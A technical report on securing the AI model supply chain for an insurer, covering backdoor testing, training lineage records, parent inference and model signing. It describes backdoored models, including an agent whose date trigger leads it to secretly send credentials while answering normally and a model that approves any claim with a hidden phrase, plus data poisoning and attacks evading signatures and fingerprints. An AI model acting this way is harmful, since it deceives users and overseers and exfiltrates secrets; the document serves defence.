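Testers who read only the answers may overlook a harmful tool call. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that was triggered when the system date was in 2026. It then made a hidden call that sent credentials to an outsider, while giving users the same response as it did without the trigger. The test environment should be isolated like the scanning machine, contain fake credentials, and record every call and its contents.

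A trigger search on P is worthwhile if an unknown account published it, or if nobody can establish who fine-tuned it. If P comes from a well-known publisher with a valid signature, the insurer can reasonably spend the time on task tests instead. The contractor's changes to D would justify a search on F even if there were no reason to suspect P. If a search finds a candidate trigger, the engineer should confirm it by trying it on new questions and on a comparable model, to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary jailbreak.

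### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose the insurer gives Q 300 claims, chosen at random from those it normally receives, and Q makes no serious errors. That does not show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, the engineer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

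If 300 claims contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A true error rate of 1% would produce a run like this only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would produce it even less often. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound.

An error rate of 1% may still be too high. If the insurer handles 50,000 claims a year, that would mean 500 serious errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. Ten claims, each reworded 30 times, give much less information than 300 separate claims, because a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly.

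Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation this only puts an upper bound of about 21% on its false-positive rate. That bound assumes the models were a random sample of the ones that companies download.

Even a correct bound may not help against a backdoor. Suppose that Q approves every claim containing a certain phrase, and that the phrase appears in one claim in 100,000. A random sample of 300 claims would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Q's average error rate would be far below the 1% bound, but an attacker could put the phrase in every claim he submitted, and Q would approve them all.

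## Recording what a model was made from

The contractor's changes to D might leave a fault in F that no practical number of test claims would reveal. If the insurer learns of the changes some other way, perhaps through a complaint from a rival repair firm, it will need a record of what went into each training run.

### Lineage as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a general model for such records called *PROV-DM*. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which readers can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is "something that occurs over a period of time and acts upon or ...", as quoted from the standard in the documentation of prov, a Python library for writing these records. An agent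 is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A derivation links one entity to another that it came from.

In the insurer's graph, P, D, F and Q are entities, and the fine-tuning and the conversion are activities:

```
P ────┐
      ├──> fine-tuning run ──> F ──> conversion run ──> Q
D ────┘           ^                        ^
                  │                        │
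            training code          conversion program
```

The arrows here point from inputs to results, while PROV relations point from a result back to its origins. In PROV, F `wasGeneratedBy` the fine-tuning run, the run `used` P and D, and F `wasDerivedFrom` both.

Recording the run makes it possible to distinguish the results if the insurer trains twice on the same P and D with different filtering rules. A simpler graph that connected D directly to F would still show D's descendants, but it would not show this difference. Recording the run also separates use from derivation. For example, a run may use a test dataset only to measure progress. F did not learn from that dataset, so the graph should not contain a derivation link between them.

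Each entity needs a digest as well as a name. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* filtered out Hugging Face models that listed themselves as their own parents. A publisher could cause this innocently by training a model further under the same name. With digests, the old and new files are separate entities, with the new one derived from the old.

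For merged models, which combine the weights of several parents, the same study recorded only the most downloaded parent, which prevents double counting in statistics. But a registry has to record every parent, because any of them may turn out to be unsafe.

### What a training run has to record

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that a training record should contain the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, logs and outputs. This is a position paper without test results. Its list has no separate entry for a parent model, which the record of any fine-tuned model needs.

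The table below adds the parent and fills in the record for F with invented values. The lockfile in the table lists the exact version of every library. The container image is the package of system files and libraries from which a server starts a container. The random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

| Field | Entry for F | Question that nobody can answer without it |
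|---|---|---|
| Parent model | `publisher/P`, revision `d15c…`, digests of all files | If P turns out to be unsafe, is F affected? |
| Dataset | D, version 7, file-list digest `4be0…` | Did F learn from the altered claims? |
| Filtering | Removed duplicates and claims still open on 1 March; kept 398,000 of 412,000 | Which claims in D did F see? |
| Sampling | Two passes through the data; storm claims drawn twice as often | How often did F see each kind of claim? |
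| Code | Commit `71fd…`, no uncommitted changes | Did a programming mistake cause F's errors? |
| Configuration | Optimiser, learning rate, batch size | Why does F differ from an earlier model with the same data? |
| Libraries | Lockfile digest `c2a8…` | Did the run use a release that later proved malicious? |
| Container image | Digest `0d9e…` | Which system files did the run use besides the listed libraries? |
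| Random seeds | 17 for data order, 42 for everything else | Do two runs differ by more than chance? |
| Hardware | Eight graphics processors, model and driver version | Could the hardware explain a small difference in a repeat run? |
| Time and operator | 3 March, 09:10 to 21:45; A. Meyer | Who can explain the run? |
| Logs | Digest `a61b…` | Did the run stop, restart or behave oddly? |
| Outputs | Digests of F's files | Which model does this record describe? |

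The parent's entry needs P's revision or the digest of its chat template, as well as the digest of its weights. The weights' digest stayed the same when P's publisher corrected the template. If the insurer's training code formats each example with P's template, F may have been trained with either version, and the weights' digest doesn't show which.

The filtering rule can change the response to an incident. Suppose the contractor altered 600 claims, and the filter removed 550 of them because they were still open on 1 March. F was then trained on only 50. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so the insurer needs to know whether F was trained on 600 or 50. If the record listed only "D, version 7", the insurer would have to assume 600.

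An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a missing entry, for example by working out the dataset version from dates. But she cannot recover a random seed that the program generated but never recorded, or an image that a colleague has since rebuilt under the same name. The training job itself should therefore write the record before anyone erases the machine.

Tan and colleagues would include some settings, such as the random seeds and the hardware details, only as hashes. A hash lets an outsider confirm a value he already has, but nobody can repeat a run from it, so the insurer's own registry needs the actual values. Even with a complete record, the insurer may not be able to reproduce F byte for byte, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. It can still repeat the procedure and check whether the new model behaves like F.

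### What the tools capture

Once an engineer creates a dataset object in her code, MLflow automatically computes a digest and a profile of the data and stores them with a name and a source, such as a cloud storage bucket. The name defaults to "dataset". In the documentation's examples, she must also call `mlflow.log_input` to attach the object to the training run. The record describes the data but does not contain it, so if she deletes the bucket, only the description remains.

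Databricks' *Log Inputs* documents the equivalent programming interface for the company's managed service. A program can send a dataset's name, digest and source type, but all three are optional. The documentation's example digest is an MD5 hash. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental changes, but attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so the insurer should also compute a digest with a stronger function such as SHA-256. It should also check which data the tool hashes, because a digest of only the first rows of a table would miss a change further down.

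In its older guidance on the SageMaker registry, AWS describes two ways to arrange an inventory. Each business unit can keep its own models, or a shared account can hold all of them along with the container images that run them. A shared account gives the insurer one place to search. But the image that runs F may differ from the one used to train it, so the training image still needs its own entry.

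A version control system for data keeps earlier states of a dataset, as Git does for code. One such system, lakeFS, works on top of cloud storage. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that lakeFS tracks changes to the stored data and that a training program can load a specific version. It is designed for a company's own data processing and doesn't help an outside customer verify where the data came from.

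| Tool | What it records | What the engineer or her program has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Digest and profile of a dataset | The dataset object, its source, a useful name, and the call that attaches it to the run |
| Databricks' interface | Whatever the program sends | Name, digest and source type |
| SageMaker registry | Model versions | Owner, training metrics and approval status |
| lakeFS | Changes to stored data | The right version in the training code |

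The filtering rule is probably the hardest entry to capture automatically, because it may be in a script that somebody ran weeks before training. The insurer can avoid the problem by treating the filtered data as a new dataset, with its own digest and a link to the filtering run.

Spoczynski and colleagues point out that experiment trackers such as Weights and Biases typically hold unauthenticated metadata, a problem signed training claims are meant to fix. Their system, Atlas, aims to collect signed records automatically during training, and they tried a prototype on two fine-tuning projects.

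There is little evidence of how well any of this works in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found many designs and prototypes for monitoring, auditing and provenance, but few evaluations in realistic production settings. Choosing the studies involved a lot of judgement, and two reviewers had low agreement when they first decided independently which full papers qualified (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

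### Records that look complete

The most common gaps are hard to notice because the field has an entry. The entry just fails to identify anything fixed.

A dataset may be identified by a path whose contents can change, as in MLflow's introductory example, which loads a table of wine measurements from a web address on the `master` branch of a code repository. That branch moves with each new commit, like `main` on Hugging Face. The digest would reveal that the table had changed since training, but it could not restore the old one. An address containing a commit identifier would lead to the original data for as long as the repository existed.

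Notebooks cause a similar problem with code. A notebook is a document in which an engineer can run pieces of code one at a time, in any order. She might commit it, change a filter from "closed claims" to "all claims", train F and then undo the change. The record would show the commit, whose code would produce a different model. The insurer can prevent this by training approved models only through a job that fetches a commit and runs it from start to finish, and by using notebooks only for experiments.

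Records often identify a parent model only by name. An entry such as "fine-tuned from `publisher/P`" doesn't show which revision the engineer used, and the name may later belong to somebody else. The insurer recorded P's revision and digests at intake, so its training job can copy them from the registry. If the job can start only when P is in the registry, no engineer can fine-tune a model that hasn't been through quarantine.

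### Datasets that the insurer cannot keep

The easiest way to preserve D is to store a copy of every version that went into a model. If that is impossible, the insurer can keep a file list. A program writes down each file's name, size and digest, then computes a digest of the finished list:

list digest = H(name 1, size 1, H(file 1); name 2, size 2, H(file 2); …)

H is the hash function, so changing any one claim also changes the list digest. With SHA-256, a 32-byte digest identifies the exact state of a dataset of any size.

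Anyone with the list and a copy of a file can later confirm that D contained that exact version of the file. If the insurer recorded the list's digest before training, nobody can change the list afterwards without being noticed.

But the digest cannot restore a lost file. It also doesn't show that the claims were true. If the contractor altered them before the program made the list, the list accurately describes the altered claims. The digest also doesn't prove that the training program read these files, or that it read nothing else. A list of only web addresses or file names is much weaker, because somebody can change the contents without changing the list.

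**Streamed data.** Suppose the insurer trains a model on claims as they arrive, without first saving them as a dataset. The training program should record where in the stream it started and stopped, along with a digest of each batch it read. If another system keeps the claims, the insurer can later fetch the same range and compare the digests. Otherwise, there is nothing to compare the digests with, so the insurer should save at least a sample of each batch.

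A data licence may require the insurer to delete its copy when the licence ends. If the contract permits, the insurer can keep the file list, the provider's version number and the licence terms. In a dispute, it can then ask the provider to confirm the digests, but only if the provider has kept the same version. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas partly for such cases. It lets someone without access to the data check signed records about the data, though they have to trust the system that made the records.

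If D is one large file and the insurer erases a customer's claim at her request, nobody can check the old digest afterward. If D lists 412,000 claims separately, each with its own digest, the other 411,999 can still be checked. The deleted claim's digest may still reveal something, because a person who knows most of the claim's details could guess the rest and test each guess against the digest. To prevent this, the program can mix a different secret random value into each claim's digest, and the insurer can delete that value along with the claim. A lawyer should decide whether the insurer may keep the digest even then.

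Deleting the claim from D doesn't remove what F learned from it. The lineage graph at least shows that F and Q descend from a version of D that contained the claim, so the insurer can decide whether to retrain.

For data that is too large to copy, the slowest step is reading it. At one gigabyte per second, computing digests for 100 terabytes takes about 28 hours on one machine, or an hour and a half on twenty. The training program has to read the data anyway, so it can compute the digests as it goes. Storage with version control can also keep an old state of the data without a full second copy.

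### Inferring a parent from the weights

If P's publisher does not say which model P came from, the insurer cannot compare P's weights with its parent's, as described earlier, or tell whether a known fault in an older model affects P. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face documented no parent. Hugging Face's field for the parent model is optional, and nobody verifies the entries.

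Similar model cards don't reliably show that one model was made from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the metadata of Hugging Face models and found that models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled that parent.

The weights are much better evidence, because fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, while two models trained from scratch have unrelated weights even if their files have the same structure. The modelDNA tool reads about half a million weights of each kind from the same positions in both models and computes their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the two lists are nearly proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The tool combines the result with three other comparisons, such as how much the weights vary in each layer, and reports a match if the estimated probability is at least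 90%. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

The comparison also works on 4-bit GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But at this precision, rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning. If the insurer lost its records, the tool could probably link Q to P but might not show whether Q came from F or directly from P.

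Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first among eight candidates every time and raised no false alarms on 107 pairs from different families. The calculation used earlier for tests without failures still allows a false-positive rate of almost 3% and a rate of ranking the right parent first as low as 79%. Those bounds assume independent cases, but the same 13 models appear in many of the 107 pairs. The test also left out wrong candidates from the same family as the true parent, which would have been the hardest to reject.

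Merged models are harder to trace, but modelDNA can sometimes recover the recipe. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average, so the sampled weights *y* of the merged model should roughly equal a mixture of its parents' weights *x*:

*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ = 1

The parents usually come from the same base model and are so similar that an ordinary fit gives meaningless shares. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the fit compare the parents' differences from the base, which are usually distinct enough to separate. For Monarch-7B, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

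The accuracy of the estimate depends on the list of candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the fit gave a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. The tool correctly did not classify this as a merge, but the shares alone could have misled a reader.

Comparing weights cannot reveal that one model was distilled from another, because the new model learns from the other's answers and never receives its weights. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who wants to conceal a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing what the model does. One of modelDNA's four comparisons is designed to withstand this, but published attacks have defeated other fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) raises the related concern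 that MoTHer, an older method, did very well on models made specifically to test it, and offers a more difficult collection of models.

### Inferring a parent from the outputs

If a supplier offers a model only as an online service, the insurer can't examine the weights. It can still compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

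1. Choose short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict.
2. Collect the next token from the model under test, from each possible parent and from a set of unrelated control models.
3. For each possible parent and control, calculate the share of prompts on which it agrees with the model under test.
4. Name the possible parent with the highest share, but only if chance is unlikely to explain its lead over all the others.

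The controls are needed because unrelated models also agree fairly often. On more than 600 Hugging Face models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (the precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents (the recall). On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

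Two medical models might agree only because they were trained on similar texts. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls for the varied collection of smaller models, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct.

A later study suggests that these results depend heavily on how the prompts are formatted. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared methods on 770 pairs of models. In many pairs, one model received prompts in plain text and the other in a chat template. With each method's threshold set so that it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of the related pairs, while *Stemma*'s own method found 87.8%. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6% and *Stemma*'s found 89.8%.

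Stemma compares models by their answers to multiple-choice questions rather than by the words they produce. It selects 40 questions that the source model consistently answers wrongly, even when the options are reordered, and that an unrelated model rarely answers the same way. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two models are related than shared correct answers, because many models answer correctly. But a match doesn't show which model came first, and Zhang and colleagues counted any two models from the same family as related, including siblings.

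Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover the direction. Their method needs the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which some online services report. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants partly keep the increase. If a candidate is the true parent, the child should therefore have improved on exactly one task and stayed about the same on the rest. The score for each possible parent is:

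score = largest change − the greater of (second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes F on letters to customers to make another model, L. The changes below are invented:

| Possible link | Change on claims | Change on letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is the parent of L | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| F is the parent of L | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| L is the parent of F | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

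The correct link has the highest score, and the reversed one has a negative score. The method then chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the original training examples, and 56% of the time when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees. A variant scored 84% with the original examples and 50% without them. The conditions were favourable, because the method was given the models' tasks and the root of each tree, and no model was missing. When the researchers compared weights instead, they recovered every link, but not which of the two linked models was the parent. The insurer should therefore compare weights whenever it can get them.

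### Marking a link as inferred

An inferred parent is a statistical finding, and its reliability depends on how many candidates the insurer tests. Suppose it tests an undocumented model against 300 public ones, only one of which is related. At Stemma's rates, it would get about three false matches on average and have an 88% chance of finding the related model. Any given match would have only about a 23% chance of being right. Bin Adil and Aamir describe even a strong result as "statistically consistent with derivation", and Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

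Treating a similarity score as proof can lead to a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis later disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

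The registry should therefore store inferred links as a different type from recorded ones. Each inferred link should include the method and its version, the digests of both models, the candidates tried, the score and the scores of unrelated pairs. The registry should never overwrite what the publisher declared. If P's page names one parent and the tool infers another from the weights, the insurer should keep both entries and ask the publisher. If the tool finds no match, the parent is still unknown, since P may descend from a model not among the candidates.

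## Signing models and their lineage records

The insurer recorded P's digests at intake, and its training job recorded what went into F. Matching digests show that P has not changed since the download, but they cannot show whether the files were ever the right ones. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point about software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*. F's training record is weaker still, because anyone who can edit the registry's database can rewrite it. Signatures help with both problems. P's publisher can sign P's files, and the insurer's own systems can sign their records of how they made F and Q.

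### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any file format and any size of model. To sign a model, a program takes four steps:

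1. It computes a digest for every file in the package, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one separate file, usually `model.sig`.

The signature file has three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The manifest sits inside an in-toto statement, a standard format for statements about files. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds the public key or certificate that a verifier needs. Signing leaves the model's files unchanged, so publishers can add a signature without repackaging them.

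To verify the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest and compares the signer with the one the user expects. It then recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. Any difference makes the whole check fail. In a Red Hat demonstration, a small IBM Granite model passed the check until the tester deleted `config.json`.

Signing each file separately would let an attacker mix versions. Suppose P's publisher signed a faulty chat template in January and a corrected one in March. An attacker could put the January template next to the March weights, and both signatures would be valid. With one signature over the complete list, this combination would fail verification.

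The list is also practical for large models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a program can compute the digests in parallel and split very large files into portions. The program can also compute one root digest from the list, so that other records can refer to the whole model by a single value. A user who needs only the safetensors files can check just those.

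A signature does not protect files that are skipped. IBM's instructions tell the user to ignore Git's own files, which are not part of the model, but an engineer who gets an error about some other file may be tempted to add it to the ignored paths too. The insurer should keep the list of permitted exclusions in the registry and delete every skipped file before it stores the package.

### Sigstore identities and company keys

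A traditional signer keeps a private key for years. If a thief copies the key, he can sign malicious files until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

1. The engineer or the training job logs in with an identity provider and receives a token that proves who it is.
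2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. A public log records the signature and the certificate.

Anyone who verifies the model later checks that the certificate contains the expected identity, then uses the log entry or a trusted timestamp to confirm that the model was signed within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the public log, but the company has to monitor the log to notice it.

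| | Sigstore | Key held by the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | The signer's login or identity token | The private key |
| What the verifier needs | The expected identity and identity provider | The public key or certificate, from a trustworthy place |
| How misuse comes to light | An unexpected entry in the log | Somebody finds a file that the organisation did not sign |
| Who else has to be reliable | The identity provider, the certificate authority and the log | The certificate authority, if there is one |
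| What outsiders can see | Who signed, and when | Nothing, until the organisation publishes the signature |

Short-lived certificates depend on software to enforce their expiry. On 22 November 2026, the security company Chainguard reported a flaw in Sigstore to its maintainers, who released fixes the same day. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature was valid for every message. This flaw, combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, would have let an attacker with a single stolen token keep signing new files indefinitely. The model-signing program is built on Sigstore's Python library, so an insurer that installed the program before the fixes should update it.

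An identity can also change hands, like an account name on a hub. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had tied publishing permission to a repository's name instead of its permanent identifier. After a report exposed the problem, npm began canceling permissions that nobody validates within 48 hours.

IBM has used both approaches. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users verify Granite models up to version 4.2 against a Sigstore identity, which is an IBM email address. From version 5.0, they check a certificate chain that leads to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. DigiCert has many customers, so a chain that ends there does not by itself identify IBM. The instructions therefore list three certificate fingerprints that must appear during the check. The insurer should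 store the expected signer with each version of a model, because a command written for Granite 4.2 will not work for 5.0.

For P, the insurer has to use whichever method the publisher chose, but it can choose its own for F and Q. A company key or a private Sigstore installation probably suits it better, because competitors could see in a public log when it released a new model.

### Which hubs and publishers sign

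*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA signs them with its own key and offers the matching certificate for download. Users should get the certificate directly from NVIDIA, because an attacker who replaces a model could put their own certificate beside the replacement.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI warns that an insider could change a model between training and signing, so it recommends signing both after training and just before publication. NVIDIA's example of a signed entry is a Llama 3.1 model, which Meta originally trained. NVIDIA's signature shows what NVIDIA released and does not replace a signature from Meta.

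IBM announced that it had signed all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although it still describes signing as experimental and warns that the procedure may change. Publishers on Hugging Face can add a signature file to their own repositories, as IBM does. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned integration with the hub itself only as a future possibility.

Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, tried a third arrangement, in which the hub signs each model during the upload with the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype, while HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, lists Kaggle among the hubs adopting it. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, which should help adoption. But the hub would also sign models uploaded by a thief who had stolen the publisher's account.

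P may therefore have no signature, leaving the insurer with only the link from the publisher's website and its own digests. The insurer can sign P at intake, as long as nobody later mistakes this for the publisher's signature. The insurer's signature would show which files came through quarantine, not who made them.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signer's key or identity signed this exact list of files, and that the files have not changed since. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can also sign a malicious model.

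An attacker who controls the publisher's release system can also sign malicious releases. This happened to Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models, in December 2024. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases of its software package came from the project's own release process and had valid signed attestations. The attackers used a stolen access token to upload a later batch without attestations. Requiring an attestation would have blocked only the later batch.

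Investigators could still use the attestations afterwards to separate the two batches. One batch pointed to a compromised release process and the other to a leaked token, and these problems need different repairs.

### in-toto attestations and SLSA levels

A signature on a manifest covers files. To sign a model's history, an engineer needs a format that connects the files to a claim about them. in-toto, an open framework for such claims, provides one. Each in-toto statement has a subject, which is one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which contains the claim. The predicate's type tells a program how to read it, and the maintainers of in-toto publish vetted types for common uses. The statement for F might contain the following, with invented values:

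```
subject          F, root digest 7d20…
predicate type   training record
predicate        inputs: P (a903…), D (4be0…)
                 code: commit 71fd…
                 container image: 0d9e…
signed by        the insurer's training service
```

The statement contains F's digest, so nobody can reuse it for another model, whereas a person can move a dashboard entry such as "tests passed" from one model to another.

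SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for the systems that build software. Its build levels indicate how difficult it would be to forge a record of a build:

| Build level | Requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the file | Anyone can write or alter the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | One build may interfere with another or reach the signing secrets |
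| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets out of their reach | The source code or other inputs may be malicious |

An attack in May 2026 showed why the difference between the second and third levels matters. According to the SLSA project's own account (SLSA, 2026), attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers planted files in a cache and took an identity token from the memory of a build machine. They used the token to sign their packages through Sigstore, which produced attestations that nobody could have told from genuine ones.

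Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build service did not meet the isolation requirements of Level 3. This seems right. The level is a property of the build service, so a user cannot determine it from the signature. Before the insurer accepts an attestation as Level 3, somebody has to examine the service or rely on an audit of it.

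The word "attestation" also covers different claims. Nesbitt explains that Python's package index normally stores a statement about who uploaded a file, while npm can also store one about the source code and the build. When the insurer checks the libraries that load Q, its rule has to name the predicate type and the permitted signers, because "must have an attestation" is too vague.

SLSA has been slow to spread even in ordinary software. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 SLSA-related issues on GitHub, which found that the main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication. Models have needs beyond those of ordinary software, and Tan and colleagues argue that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out the history of training data, how models develop from one another, and how they behave in use.

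### A release check based on signed claims

Tan and colleagues propose to fill this gap with two groups of claims. The training claims cover the data, code, environment and settings discussed earlier. The release claims concern the safe use of the finished model:

- its name, version and digest
- its file formats, including a promise that the package contains no pickle
- whether it includes custom code or conversion programs
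- the results of file scans and the versions of the scanners
- a summary of the tests
- the permissions it needs, such as network or file access

The producer records the training claims as in-toto statements, signs them through Sigstore and ties them to the model's digest. The release claims go into a bill of materials, together with the scan reports and signatures that support them. Before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment, a program checks the formats, verifies any signatures and runs its own file scans. It can also use warnings from security tools that monitor the model as it runs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

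The design realistically allows for models without signed records. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe file format. The program quarantines it and records what the team could do, such as converting the files or asking the publisher for a signature. If a test run then shows an unexpected network connection, the program blocks the model.

Tan and colleagues report no measurements of the delay for each model, the number of false alarms or how often staff ask for exceptions, but they plan to collect them. They also plan to measure coverage, which they define as the share of steps in an attack for which at least one rule raises an alert. This measure may overstate how well the system detects attacks. For example, an alert about a missing signature would count as detecting a backdoor, even if the program would have raised the same alert for a harmless unsigned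 model.

### The three stages of the Coalition for Secure AI

A company that has never signed a model can't build all of this at once. CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the company does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | Signs each model as a sealed package | F and Q each have a signature |
| 2. Linked signatures | Connects each model's signature with those of its inputs | Q's record leads to F, and F's to P and D |
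| 3. Structured attestations | Signs detailed claims and enforces rules on them automatically | A program rejects any model trained on data that nobody approved |

The first level needs little more than the OMS program. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, support for signed histories was still planned for future versions of that program, so a company that wants the second level may need other in-toto tools. The first level prevents a hub or storage provider from altering a model unnoticed. Only the second level helps with the contractor's altered claims, because it leads from D to F and Q.

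CoSAI expects that a company with detailed records will receive models from partners that have only basic signatures, and advises it to still do whatever partial verification is possible. The insurer is in this position with P.

### Trusted hardware

An administrator or intruder who controls an ordinary training server can make it sign a false record. Atlas, a system from Spoczynski and colleagues, reduces this risk by training models inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The processor also computes a cryptographic hash of the software that starts there, so an outsider can check which program ran.

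A program beside the training job first checks the inputs' records, then computes the digests of all inputs and outputs. When the job finishes, the program signs a new record with a key created inside the protected area. The new record includes the digest of each input's record, so nobody can replace an earlier record without invalidating the later ones. A transparency log stores the signed record, and users can add entries to the log but can't change old ones.

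Spoczynski and colleagues ran two test projects. In one they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards. In the other they fine-tuned rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, built on models with about two billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests, mainly because producing the records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary.

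The prototype relied on Intel's central processors for protection, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that supporting graphics processors remains difficult. The insurer trained F on eight graphics processors, so Atlas as tested would not have covered most of the work. The hardware has improved since. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the company OPAQUE ran a hardware check on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. OPAQUE's standard controls which machines may decrypt a model and does not record training, so the check shows only that one necessary part is available.

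Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, the log and the verifiers are honest, and the participants protect their keys. It excludes physical attacks on the machines, which matters when the insurer rents its servers, because the provider's staff have physical access to them. Help Net Security points out that if someone extracts the key from a chip, a verifier cannot detect the theft from a valid signature.

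### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another, without revealing the private data it used, that it performed a calculation correctly. For a fine-tuned model, the supplier would prove that it started from a known parent, used the data it had committed to and followed the declared training procedure. The customer could check this without seeing the data or relying on a chip.

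*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving how a model was fine-tuned. Before training, the supplier publishes a digest that commits it to a particular dataset. The system then produces a proof for each training step, showing that the supplier drew the examples from that dataset and updated the weights by the stated rule, and combines these proofs into one.

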